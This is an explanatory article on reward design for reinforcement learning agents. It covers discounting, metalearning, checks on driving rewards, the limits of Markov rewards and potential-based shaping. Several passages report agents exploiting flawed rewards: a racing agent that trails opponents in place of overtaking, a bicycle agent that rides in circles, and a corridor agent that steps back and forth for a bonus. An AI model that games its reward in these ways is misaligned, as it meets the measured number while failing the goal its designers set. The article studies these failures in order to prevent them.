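# Metalearning and reward design: choosing objective functions for learning agents

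## Rewards, goals and learning on two levels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a single number, the reward, that indicates how well it is doing. Engineers have used it to master Go and to steer balloons through the stratosphere. Someone has to choose the reward for each project, and this work is called reward design. In metalearning, a second learning process does part of this work by adjusting the reward, or how the program learns from it, based on how well the program ends up performing.

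### Observation, action, reward

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. In Cart Pole, an old test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. At each step it receives an observation (where the cart is, how far the pole leans), picks an action, and gets a new observation and a reward, typically +1 for every step on which the pole has not fallen. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The policy can be a table in a small problem, but in a large one it is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights so that actions with good consequences become more likely.

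Good consequences often arrive late, so the agent has to look past the next reward to the return, which is the sum of rewards over a run. Most algorithms discount that sum: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 with the symbol γ. For three steps,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃.

Suppose a cleaning robot loses 1 unit of reward on each of two steps across a room and then gains 10 for reaching its charging dock. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. Staying still would earn 0, so the trip is worth making. With γ = 0.3, the same trip returns −1 − 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.4, so the best policy is to stay still. Changing the discount factor alone changes the best policy, and the switch happens at about γ = 0.37. If the environment or the policy involves chance, the objective is to maximise the average return over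 many runs.

Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that discounting by γ is equivalent to not discounting when the agent has a constant 1 − γ chance of dying at each step, which is one in ten at γ = 0.9. They also give practical reasons for keeping γ away from 1. A robot must recharge before its battery runs out, and forecasts of the distant future are unreliable when the environment is random or changing. Learning also gets harder as 1/(1 − γ) grows. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), gives the rule of thumb that γ should be 1 − 1/n when the goal is about n steps away, which is 0.99 for a hundred steps.

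Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and thermostats, usually minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The robot's costs would be 1, 1 and −10, with a discounted sum of −6.2. The policy that minimises this sum is the one that maximises the return.

### The number the agent gets and the result the designer wants

A reinforcement learning algorithm works for any reward. If the dock's reward changes from +10 to −10, the same code will learn to keep away from it. Textbooks therefore treat the reward and the environment as parts of the problem, and the learner as the solver. Singh, Lewis and colleagues write in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the source and meaning of rewards are "irrelevant to RL theory and algorithms". The boundary between problem and learner is logical and need not follow the machine's casing. An animal's reward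 signals all arise inside its body, so Singh and colleagues divide the environment into an external part and an internal part that produces the reward.

Fixing the reward outside the agent stops the agent from awarding itself a high reward for doing nothing, and lets researchers compare different agents on one scale. But it leaves the theory with no account of how the designer should choose the reward. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) separates the question of how to maximise rewards from the question of where they come from, and states plainly that they come from people. Even the reward for Go, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move, took a human decision, because the end of a Go game is not always clear-cut and the programmers had to adopt a scoring rule that a computer can apply to any position.

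The reward and the goal nearly coincide in Go, but they usually differ, so it helps to name them separately. The task measure is the designer's score of how well a whole run achieved the goal; papers also call it fitness, true reward or performance metric. The training reward is the number the agent gets at each step and learns to increase. When OpenAI trained a team of agents for the video game Dota 2, the goal was to win, but the training reward was a weighted sum of many signals from the game, with weights chosen by Dota experts. Mathewson recounts that in a trial with reward only for winning and losing, training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while partway.

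The same gap can do harm. Sony's researchers trained an agent to race in the game Gran Turismo by rewarding it for progress around the track. When the agent was behind a fast enough opponent, it learned to follow, because it could collect plenty of reward that way without risking a collision by overtaking. It was failing as a racing driver even though it earned a good training reward. The researchers noticed because they judged it by something other than the reward, and they added a bonus for passing.

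The two numbers can differ in form as well as in content. A task measure scores a finished run and need not be a sum over steps, discounted or not. Singh and colleagues simulated an agent that looks for food in boxes on a small grid, and defined its fitness as the number of times it ate in its lifetime. The agent learned with a discount factor of 0.99, but they stress that this factor belongs to the agent and does not enter the fitness calculation. This distinction matters for the cleaning robot, because lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.3 changed what the robot would learn to do without changing its owner's wish for a charged robot. Separating the two numbers also makes it possible to ask which training reward leads a given agent to the highest fitness. Singh and colleagues state this question formally as the search for an optimal reward.

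### The inner loop and the outer loop

Designers already run a procedure of this kind by hand. They train an agent on some reward, look at the result, change the reward and train again. Each training run is the inner loop, which improves the policy while the reward and the learning method stay fixed. The outer loop uses the trained agent as evidence for improving the reward or the learning method between runs, and learning in this loop is called metalearning.

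A program can choose the reward function in place of the designer. For the food-in-boxes agent, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions by brute force, let agents learn under each for whole lifetimes of 10,000 or 20,000 steps, and compared how much food the agents ate. Evolution works similarly, since selection acts on a species' built-in rewards over generations and each animal learns from those rewards during its life. This two-level arrangement can require a lot of computation, because one step of the outer loop can take an entire training run of the inner loop.

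Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form. A learning algorithm is a function f that turns data D, the record of what the agent observed, did and earned, into the parameters φ of a policy. If f itself has adjustable parameters θ, then

φ = f_θ(D),

and the outer loop looks for the θ whose policies score best. To compute the score, they let the agent live through H episodes on a task, treat the first K as free practice, add up the returns of the remaining H − K, and average over many tasks. This score uses the reward that comes with each task. An outer loop of this sort can make an agent better at earning its reward, but it has no means of discovering that the reward was a poor statement of the goal. For that, the outer score has to be a separate task measure.

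θ can stand for the reward itself, as in the search over 54,000 candidates. It can also be the learning settings, often called hyperparameters: the discount factor, the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates), or the amount of random exploration. Or it can be the update rule, which turns experience into changes in the agent; some work replaces the textbook formula for this with a neural network. Lange's *Meta-Policy Gradients* surveys outer loops that have tuned each of these, mostly by calculus. In that approach, the agent collects experience and updates itself, then collects fresh experience with the updated policy. The meta-gradient is the derivative of the new score with respect to θ, taken through the agent's own update, and it gives the direction in which to adjust θ. Where this derivative takes too much computation, evolutionary search can tune θ instead,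 but it needs many more trial runs.

These targets overlap. The discount factor is a learning setting, but changing it changed which policy was best for the cleaning robot, much as a new reward would have.

The outer loop still needs a human designer. Beck and colleagues observe that it shifts human effort from writing the algorithm to building the training environments and deciding what θ may vary. The outer loop also needs far more data than ordinary training, and a learning method that fits one set of tasks may do worse on others.

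### How "metalearning" got its meanings

In his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*, Schmidhuber (1987) argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. In the thesis, subtitled "The meta-meta-... hook", he also proposed applying a system's strategies to themselves, so that the methods for improving methods could improve too. He illustrated this with a simple self-modifying programming language, but conceded that the computers of the time fell well short of what real self-reference would require.

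Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist, used "metalearning" in a narrower sense. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, Doya (1999) wrote that learning robots worked only in laboratories because a human expert had to tune their learning settings for each task. Even primitive animals manage without an expert, so he inferred that the brain has some mechanism for adjusting its own settings, and he called that capability metalearning. He proposed that the mechanism relies on four neuromodulators, chemicals that a few small groups of cells release across much of the brain. Dopamine would carry the error signal, the gap between the outcome and what the animal expected. Serotonin would set the discount factor, noradrenaline the balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, and acetylcholine the learning rate. His 2002 paper *Metalearning and Neuromodulation* set out the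 same scheme and is the one later authors cite.

Later evidence supports parts of Doya's proposal. OIST describes experiments in which serotonin cells fired more while rats waited for food, and others in which switching such cells on made animals more patient. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 107 placebo-controlled drug studies. As Doya predicted, raising serotonin made volunteers discount delayed rewards less. The effect was 0.35 standard deviations, with a confidence interval (0.02 to 0.67) that only just excludes zero. Dopamine improved learning from reward, as an error signal should, but it also reduced discounting slightly. It looks doubtful that each chemical controls only one setting. Other work that OIST cites links serotonin to the learning rate, which Doya had assigned to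 acetylcholine.

Doya's idea also led to a working algorithm. Schweighofer and Doya make small random changes to the learning rate, the exploration setting and the discount factor, and shift each in the direction of the changes that preceded higher reward. In simulations of a decision task and a control task, the method found good values and kept adjusting them when the environment changed. It also added five new parameters, and they asked whether these would need a meta-meta-learning algorithm in turn. This is Schmidhuber's regress again, and in practice a person ends it by fixing the top level by hand.

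In current machine learning, the word most often has a different meaning, which is fast adaptation to new tasks. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that must work in a kitchen it has never seen. Training from scratch in each customer's home would be slow and dangerous, so the maker trains it across many kitchens until it can learn a new one in a handful of attempts. One well-known method, MAML, learns starting weights from which a single ordinary learning step on the new task gives a good policy. Another, RL², trains a network with a memory that persists from one episode to the next. Its weights stay fixed in the new kitchen, and all the adaptation happens in the memory. Large language models do something similar when they pick up a task from examples in the prompt. RL² can be close to the best possible learner on the kind of task it trained on, but it may fail on unfamiliar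 ones, where MAML's ordinary learning step can still make progress.

Learning an objective or an update rule is a different aim from fast adaptation. The inner loop may run for thousands of episodes, and the goal is a general learning method, or at least one that improves a single long training run. The choice of outer score depends on the aim. Hospedales and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, note that measuring performance at the end of the inner loop favours a good final result. An agent that must cope from the start needs a score that also counts the early episodes. Fast adaptation also depends on having many related tasks to train on, whereas an outer loop can tune a reward or a learning setting while a single agent trains on a single task. The only combination on which Beck and colleagues know of no research is a single task with a very short lifetime, because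 the agent's life would end before the outer loop had learned anything it could use.

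## Stating the goal and checking a reward against it

A person has to write the task measure, which is hard. For example, most people can tell a good drive from a bad one, but there is no agreed formula for the difference.

### From outcomes to a task measure

The designer starts by listing the outcomes that matter and the people they matter to. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. The people include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, manufacturers, regulators and residents. The weight each group deserves can differ between regions, and even between trips in the same car, so a single measure may not work everywhere.

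A designer's first list of goals tends to mix ends with means. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest asking repeatedly why each item matters until only basic aims remain. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both ways to save time, and avoiding tolls is a way to save money. The designer then chooses a measure for each aim, such as trip duration in seconds for time or a satisfaction score for comfort. If an agent could game one of these measures, they advise using several, chosen so that gaming all of them at once would require something close to the behaviour the designer wants. They support this advice only with argument and report no experiments.

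Even simple aims are awkward to measure. Knox and colleagues tried to write formulas for progress, obeying the law and passenger comfort. The obvious measure of progress, the share of the route completed, gives the same average score to a car that always stops exactly halfway and a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most commuters would much prefer the second. Breaking the law leads to fines, hours lost in court and possibly prison, which have no common unit. Passenger surveys are intrusive and people report their own feelings unreliably, so a better sign of comfort might be whether the passenger uses the service again.

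Official statistics don't solve the problem. California requires companies to report disengagements, the occasions when the self-driving mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A cautious safety driver who intervenes often lowers the miles per disengagement but raises the miles per collision. Each of these numbers also covers only two of the outcomes on the list, distance and one kind of bad event.

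The designer still has to combine the outcomes into one score, usually a weighted sum, and people struggle to choose the weights. One option is to convert every outcome to money, as governments already do for risk to life. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Another option is to ask people to choose between pairs of described outcomes, such as a faster trip with harder braking and a slower, smoother one. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and Shi and Knox describe a way to pick questions so that each answer rules out a large share of the remaining combinations. A weighted sum can also be the wrong form. For example, if success means arriving without a collision, no amount of punctuality should make up for a crash.

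### From the measure to a reward at each step

The next job is to turn the task measure into a reward for each step. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends finding a per-step version of each outcome that adds up to its value for the whole run. If the goal is to leave a maze quickly, a reward of −1 per step does this exactly, because the return is minus the time taken. With a reward of +1 for every move towards the exit, the return is the number of such moves, which an agent can increase forever by stepping back and forth.

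A car's progress at each step is the decrease in its remaining distance divided by the length of the route. Over a completed trip these fractions add up to 1, and driving away from the destination subtracts from the total. Many published reward functions use speed or distance traveled instead. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car can earn such a reward while heading the wrong way.

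A penalty for time can make crashing better than waiting. Suppose a driving agent loses 0.1 points for every second on the road and 100 for a crash, which ends the run, and a fallen tree blocks the only route. Waiting half an hour would lose it 180 points, so it does better by driving into the tree. Each penalty looks sensible on its own, and the designer sees the fault only by adding them up over a whole run.

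Discounting can also make the sum of step rewards a poor measure of a whole run. A driving agent often makes ten decisions a second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its value, and a reward a minute away counts for about 0.25%. Knox therefore recommends no discounting in the task measure when runs have a natural end, even if the learning algorithm discounts to keep training stable.

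### What one number per step can express

All this assumes that a sum of rewards can express the goal. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives, where each reward is a single number.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied whether Markov rewards can capture every task a designer might state. A Markov reward depends on the current situation, the action and what comes next, but not on earlier history. Nearly all reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind. The designer could state a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (records of single runs). The rankings could be partial, leaving some pairs unranked. They proved that each of these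 three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

Their simplest example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A Markov reward for a step east is the same whether the step continues an eastward walk or breaks off a northward one. In a variant of another of their examples, suppose a delivery van passes two junctions in turn, over and over, and must turn left at exactly one of them. If "left at the first, right at the second" is optimal, left is a best choice at the first junction and right is a best choice at the second. If "right, then left" is optimal too, both turns are best choices at both junctions. Turning left at both is then also optimal, even though it breaks the requirement. Including the last turn in the description of the current situation solves this problem.

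Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a small, fully known environment, and either returns a reward that captures the task or correctly reports that none exists. They tested it on random sets of acceptable policies and found that, in nearly every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the sets, so the problem is not confined to contrived cases. Their paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), leaves open what happens when the designer does not know the environment exactly, and how the choice of reward affects the agent's learning.

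Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, came at the question from the other side and asked what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles between histories, and find five conditions. Four come from the classical theory of utility:

- The designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
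- Preferences do not run in circles.
- If A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee a utility for each whole history, but the reward at a given step might still depend on everything that came before. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a Markov reward r such that

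u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where u is the utility and h is the rest of the history. This is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The van's task breaks the fifth condition, since the value of a left turn depends on the turn before it.

Some ordinary goals break the other conditions. Suppose a taxi firm wants the fastest service it can run with an average crash risk of at most 1 in a million trips. It rejects a fast car with a risk of 2 in a million and chooses a slower one with a risk of 1 in a million. Now suppose a coin toss decides, for each trip, whether the car runs. Both risks halve, so the fast car meets the limit and the firm switches to it. Mixing both options with the same alternative, not running, has reversed the firm's preference, which the third condition in the list forbids. A single reward therefore cannot, in general,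 express a hard limit on an average.

The first condition is the most contentious, because it leaves no room for values that a person cannot rank against each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode only goals whose values are all comparable and share a common scale. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues for keeping several rewards separate and disputes the view that maximising a single number is the more general approach. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare several other formal languages, including temporal logic, which can state rules about the order of events. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that single rewards remain standard largely because they are convenient to compute with.

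In practice, designers rarely run into these limits first. A single number can easily rank a parked car above a crashed one, yet most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined get this ranking wrong.

### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail, usually writing to the researchers for missing information, and developed eight checks for reward functions. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing one of the others is a warning.

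The first check is for unsafe shaping, which mixes rewards for how to drive with rewards for what driving should achieve. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly did this, and two more arguably did. They rewarded cars for steering straight, keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These are decent habits, but a driver should sometimes leave the lane to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used such hints. None of the eight separated the hints from the goal or used a known method for adding hints without changing which policy is best.

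Next, the designer compares two runs that everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues chose a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. That ranking is defensible for one of the seven, which was for a racing game where a crash does no harm, but not for the other six. The lecture shows how easily this happens with a car that earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for the crash that follows. Its return is 3, while the parked car gets 0.

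The third check looks at risk. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −100. The order is right, but the sizes matter too. If the car completes the trip with probability p and crashes otherwise, driving and parking have the same expected return when

10p − 100(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 10/11. This p is called the indifference point. At any crash chance below 1 in 11, the reward favours driving. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 105 km: ten full trips and half of another. To lower the acceptable chance to 1 in a million, the crash would have to cost about 10 million.

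These numbers are invented, but they are close to a real case. One of the published rewards, for crossing intersections with a blocked view, gave +1 for getting across and −10 for a collision, with a small penalty for each step. Leaving that penalty aside, its threshold is also 1 in 11. It was one of only two rewards that scored the parked car above the crash. Knox and colleagues also estimated how far drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans drive per collision, and none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Under the strictest, driving would still score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. The teenage figure is a rough estimate, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

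One argument for lenient penalties is that the agent drives badly early in training, so a realistic crash penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the task measure keeps the full penalty for a crash. Very large penalties do need care, because some algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range. Clipping to between −1 and 1 would turn a crash penalty of −1,000,000 into −1, which an arrival worth +1 would cancel.

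The fourth check, for loopholes, requires a trained agent. When the agent does something undesirable, the designer compares the return for that run with the return for the same run with the bad behaviour edited out. If the original run has the higher return, the reward is encouraging the behaviour. In a classic loophole, the agent drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. Knox and colleagues found nothing so dramatic in the driving papers, probably because the researchers had already fixed the obvious failures. They did find a racing car that stayed in the middle of the track instead of following a good racing line, because its reward favoured that position.

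The simplest of the checks that give warnings is to look for outcomes missing from the reward. A driving reward that leaves out comfort gives a smooth ride and a violent one the same score. In a 2024 review of driving rewards, Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications that leave out comfort. They also found that many rewards give the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. One remedy they describe is to multiply the penalty by the square of the car's speed plus a constant, so that faster crashes are penalized more.

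A reward can also count the same outcome twice. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair bills both count damage to the car, but the designer can't drop either one, because the first also covers injuries and the second also covers ordinary wear. Instead, the designer has to split them into parts that don't overlap.

The last two warnings concern how researchers work. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. A later study of expert designers confirmed that this can tailor a reward to one algorithm. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, length of time step and rules for ending a run, all of which other researchers need to repeat the checks.

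### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Checking one pair of runs gives a yes or a no. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the same idea into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task ranks a set of runs, or gambles between runs. The program ranks the same set by expected return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

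σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their driving example, a successful trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a car with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of crashing, has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This places the gamble above the parked car, but a sensible person would rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

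The calculation doesn't require training an agent on the reward or having a perfect reward to compare it with. The score also stays the same if the designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which doesn't change the task.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked on a small grid where an agent must find food but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The agent's success was the number of steps it spent without hunger. Each participant saw a ranking of 12 runs and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions, seeing either the functions alone, the functions with the coefficient, or the functions with the coefficient and a chart. The researchers trained agents on all the rewards to find out which choices were right.

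| What participants saw | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a chart | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the score, more than half of the participants did no better than guessing. The differences in accuracy and workload were statistically significant. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient alone, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison also leaves out the time an expert would need to produce the ranking. The researchers generated the ranking from the task measure itself instead of using an expert, so the participants had a cleaner guide than a person would provide.

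Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated moon lander, this time using preferences that a person had supplied. Six of them saw the coefficient and five saw only the returns. Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the second group's. With groups this small, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The work was still laborious, as participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

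Researchers have begun to use the coefficient to compare ways of writing rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method for building a reward before the agent takes any steps. A language model proposes the outcomes to measure and a plausible range for each. The program then generates pairs of runs within those ranges, collects a preference for each pair, and fits the weights to those preferences. When a language model supplied the preferences from a realistic written description of the goal, an insulin-dosing reward scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description. On a highway task that balanced speed against safe distances, the new method scored −0.03 and the directly written reward scored 0.27. No people judged the generated runs, some of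 which are physically impossible, so how well people could judge them is unknown.

### What the checks miss

A check can only cover the behaviour someone thought to include. Comparing following with passing before training would have exposed the flaw in the reward that taught Sony's racing agent to follow its opponents. Muslimani and colleagues advise ranking runs that differ widely, and on their grid 12 well-chosen runs gave nearly the same scores as 1,200. Harder tasks need more data. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the coefficient needed about 100 preferences before it was comfortably better than chance at predicting which trained agents would win later comparisons.

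Ranking only outcomes that are certain also hides mistakes about risk. Without the gamble in the driving example, the person and the reward both rank success first, parked second and crash last. The coefficient rises from 0.67 to 1, although the reward still favours a car that crashes on one trip in ten over one that stays parked.

A reward can also get a high score despite a serious error, because the coefficient counts every pair equally. Twelve ranked runs make 66 pairs, and a single reversed pair leaves a score of 0.97. If that pair is the top two, the reward ranks the person's second choice first, and training pushes the agent towards that run instead of the person's first choice.

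The checks also can't correct errors in the person's ranking. If the ranking is careless, or reflects the passengers' wishes and ignores the pedestrians', a reward can match it perfectly and still be a poor statement of the goal. Even a reward that passes every check may be hard to learn from. A car that is rewarded only on arrival may never arrive by chance, so it would have nothing to learn from, and designers are therefore tempted to add hints to the reward.

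## Adding hints to a reward without changing the goal

An agent that explores at random rarely finds a reward that comes only at the end of a long task. Suppose a door opens after 20 correct presses in a row, each a choice between two buttons. Random pressing succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Even after a success, the agent has to work out which of its actions mattered.

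Designers give the agent hints through a shaping reward, an extra reward for signs of progress. The agent trains on the sum of the original reward and the shaping reward, but the designer judges it by the original reward alone.

### When a hint changes the best policy

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with an extra reward for progress. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the extra reward repeatedly (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example from soccer, where an agent with a bonus for touching the ball might keep touching it instead of trying to win. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined also contain unsafe hints.

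The arithmetic is easy to follow in a corridor. The goal is three steps away, reaching it earns 2 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. The designer adds 1 for every step towards the goal. Going straight there then earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.33.

Stepping forward and back for ever earns 1 on every other step, which adds up to

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal. Subtracting 1 for each step back would fix the reward in this corridor, but a designer needs a rule that works in any environment.

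### Hints built from a potential

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell supplied such a rule in 1999. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which rates how promising the situation is. The hint for moving from s to the next situation s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

the discounted potential of the next situation minus the potential of the present one. They proved that adding F to a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks.

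The proof adds up the hints over a run, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

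In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −3 at the start, then −2, −1 and 0. The three steps forward now earn hints of 1.2, 1.1 and 1. A step back to the start earns 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7.

| Behaviour | No hint | +1 per step forward | Potential-based hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1.62 | 4.33 | 4.62 |
| Forward and back for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 3 |
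| Standing still for ever | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The potential-based hint adds exactly 3 to each return, so going straight wins by 1.62, as it did with no hint. Individual steps can still earn odd amounts, such as 0.3 for each step spent standing still at the start, but no behaviour can collect more than 3 in hints over a whole run.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of hint based on the current situation, the action and the next situation is safe in every environment. A designer who knows more about a particular environment may still find other hints that are safe there.

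### Where the run ends

Many runs end, and then the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can matter, because the agent's actions help decide where it finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, entering the first contributes 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and entering the second contributes 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109, so the agent learns to prefer the wrong state.

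The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where a run stops, even if a time limit cuts the run off. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the hint on the last step instead, but that fails because the potentials one step before the end can have the same imbalance.

The remedy can have the awkward side effect of giving an inexperienced agent an immediate positive reward for failing. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes an agent that must fetch coffee without breaking any decorations, since a breakage ends the run. With automatically computed potentials and γ = 0.9, breaking a decoration earns a hint of 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1.0 afterwards. The guarantee still holds. Standing still without the coffee earns 0.09 a step, which with discounting also adds up to 0.9 over an endless run, so the two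 behaviours remain equal in value, as they were when both were worth 0 without the hints.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode also gives the agent less guidance. If only the goal earns a reward, every failed run then gets the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore leaves non-zero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee to speed up learning more.

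### A hint as a first guess

Many algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each situation, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After every step, Q-learning moves the Q-value for the action it took towards a target, the reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next situation. The size of the move depends on the error, which is the gap between the Q-value and the target.

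Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two such learners with the same experience. One gets potential-based hints. The other gets none, but its Q-values start higher by Φ(s). The first learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

and the second learner's is

r + γ max[Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

These are the same terms in a different order, so both learners change their Q-values by the same amount at every step. Their Q-values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a situation. The learners therefore behave identically under any rule for choosing actions that depends only on differences between Q-values, as the common rules do.

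A potential is a first guess at how good each situation is, and experience gradually corrects it. If the Q-values are stored in a small table, the designer can write the guess into the table as the initial values. A neural network has no such table, so adding the hint to the reward is still useful there.

The equivalence also explains how a hint can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that when Q-values start too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to reach the goal for the first time. When they start too high and the environment has no randomness, the agent needs only polynomial time, because it keeps trying actions it still overrates.

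The ideal guess is the true value of each situation, meaning the return that the best policy would earn from there. In the corridor these values are 1.62, 1.8 and 2. With them as potentials, each step towards the goal earns 0 in total, standing still at the start earns −0.16, and stepping back to the start earns −0.34, so the agent can pick the best action from the next reward alone. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning*, prove that this holds in general, on average over any randomness in the environment. The true values aren't known before a task is solved, so the researchers use metalearning to estimate them from many related tasks and then adapt the estimate to a new one.

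Even perfect potentials can fail if they don't suit the agent's starting Q-values. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent the true values as potentials on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but had not learned the route after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look better than the best one, so the agent has to try them all. When Q-values start at −1, a mediocre action soon looks better than the untried ones, and the agent sticks with it.

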